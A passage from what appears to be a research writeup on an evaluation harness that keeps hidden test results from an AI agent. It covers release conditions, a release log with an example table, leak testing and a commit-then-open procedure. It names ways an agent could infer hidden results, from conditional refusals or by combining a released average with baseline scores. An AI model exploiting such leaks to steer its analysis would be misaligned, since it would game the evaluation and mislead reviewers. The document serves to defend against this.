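If a request fails only the third condition, the harness can delay the release until the agent has frozen its analysis. A refusal must depend on the request and never on the hidden data. If the harness released a plot only when the two methods looked similar, the agent could infer from a refusal that they differ.

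The log should contain the exact output, the data behind it, the time, the agents that received it, who approved it, and copies of the analysis code from before and after the release. The table is a shortened example.

| Entry | What the agent received | Data behind it | What the agent then changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 synthetic runs | Invented scores | Wrote the analysis |
| 2 | 20 baseline scores | Earlier runs of A | Switched to a rank-based test |
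| 3 | Ten answers from an extra run of each method | Runs that don't count | Corrected how the scorer reads answers |
| 4 | A refusal to release the average of all 40 scores | None | Nothing |
| 5 | "Fail" from the code check | All 40 hidden runs | Handled missing answers |
| 6 | "Pass" from the code check | All 40 hidden runs | Nothing, then committed |

A reviewer can reconstruct from this log what the agent knew when it committed. Only entries 5 and 6 depended on the hidden runs, so the agent could have learned only two verdicts from those runs. The reviewer can also check whether the baseline scores in entry 2 justify the switch to a rank-based test. If the harness had released the average requested in entry 4, the reviewer could have combined it with the baseline scores to estimate B's average.

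JFC, as Moreno and colleagues describe it, has part of this system. It strictly specifies what each subagent receives and produces, and it keeps a log that agents can add to but not rewrite. A release log also needs to record refusals and the exact outputs. The harness should write it, because an agent may leave out something it doesn't recognise as a leak.

### The order of steps

1. **Define.** The designers write down the outcome, the threshold for a win, the smallest difference worth detecting and the rule for failed runs.
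2. **Hide.** Before the first run finishes, the harness sends the scores, answers and trained models to storage that the agent cannot read or list.
3. **Release.** The harness returns what the policy permits, applies the four conditions to any new request and logs each answer.
4. **Test for leaks.** The designers run the classifier test on the whole series of releases, once before the first real release and again before commitment. If the second test reveals a serious leak, they train new models for the final comparison.
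5. **Commit.** The harness stores the finished analysis where the agent can't change it and stops accepting requests.
6. **Open.** The harness runs the stored analysis once on the hidden data and saves the result before showing it to the agent. Any later correction appears beside that first result.
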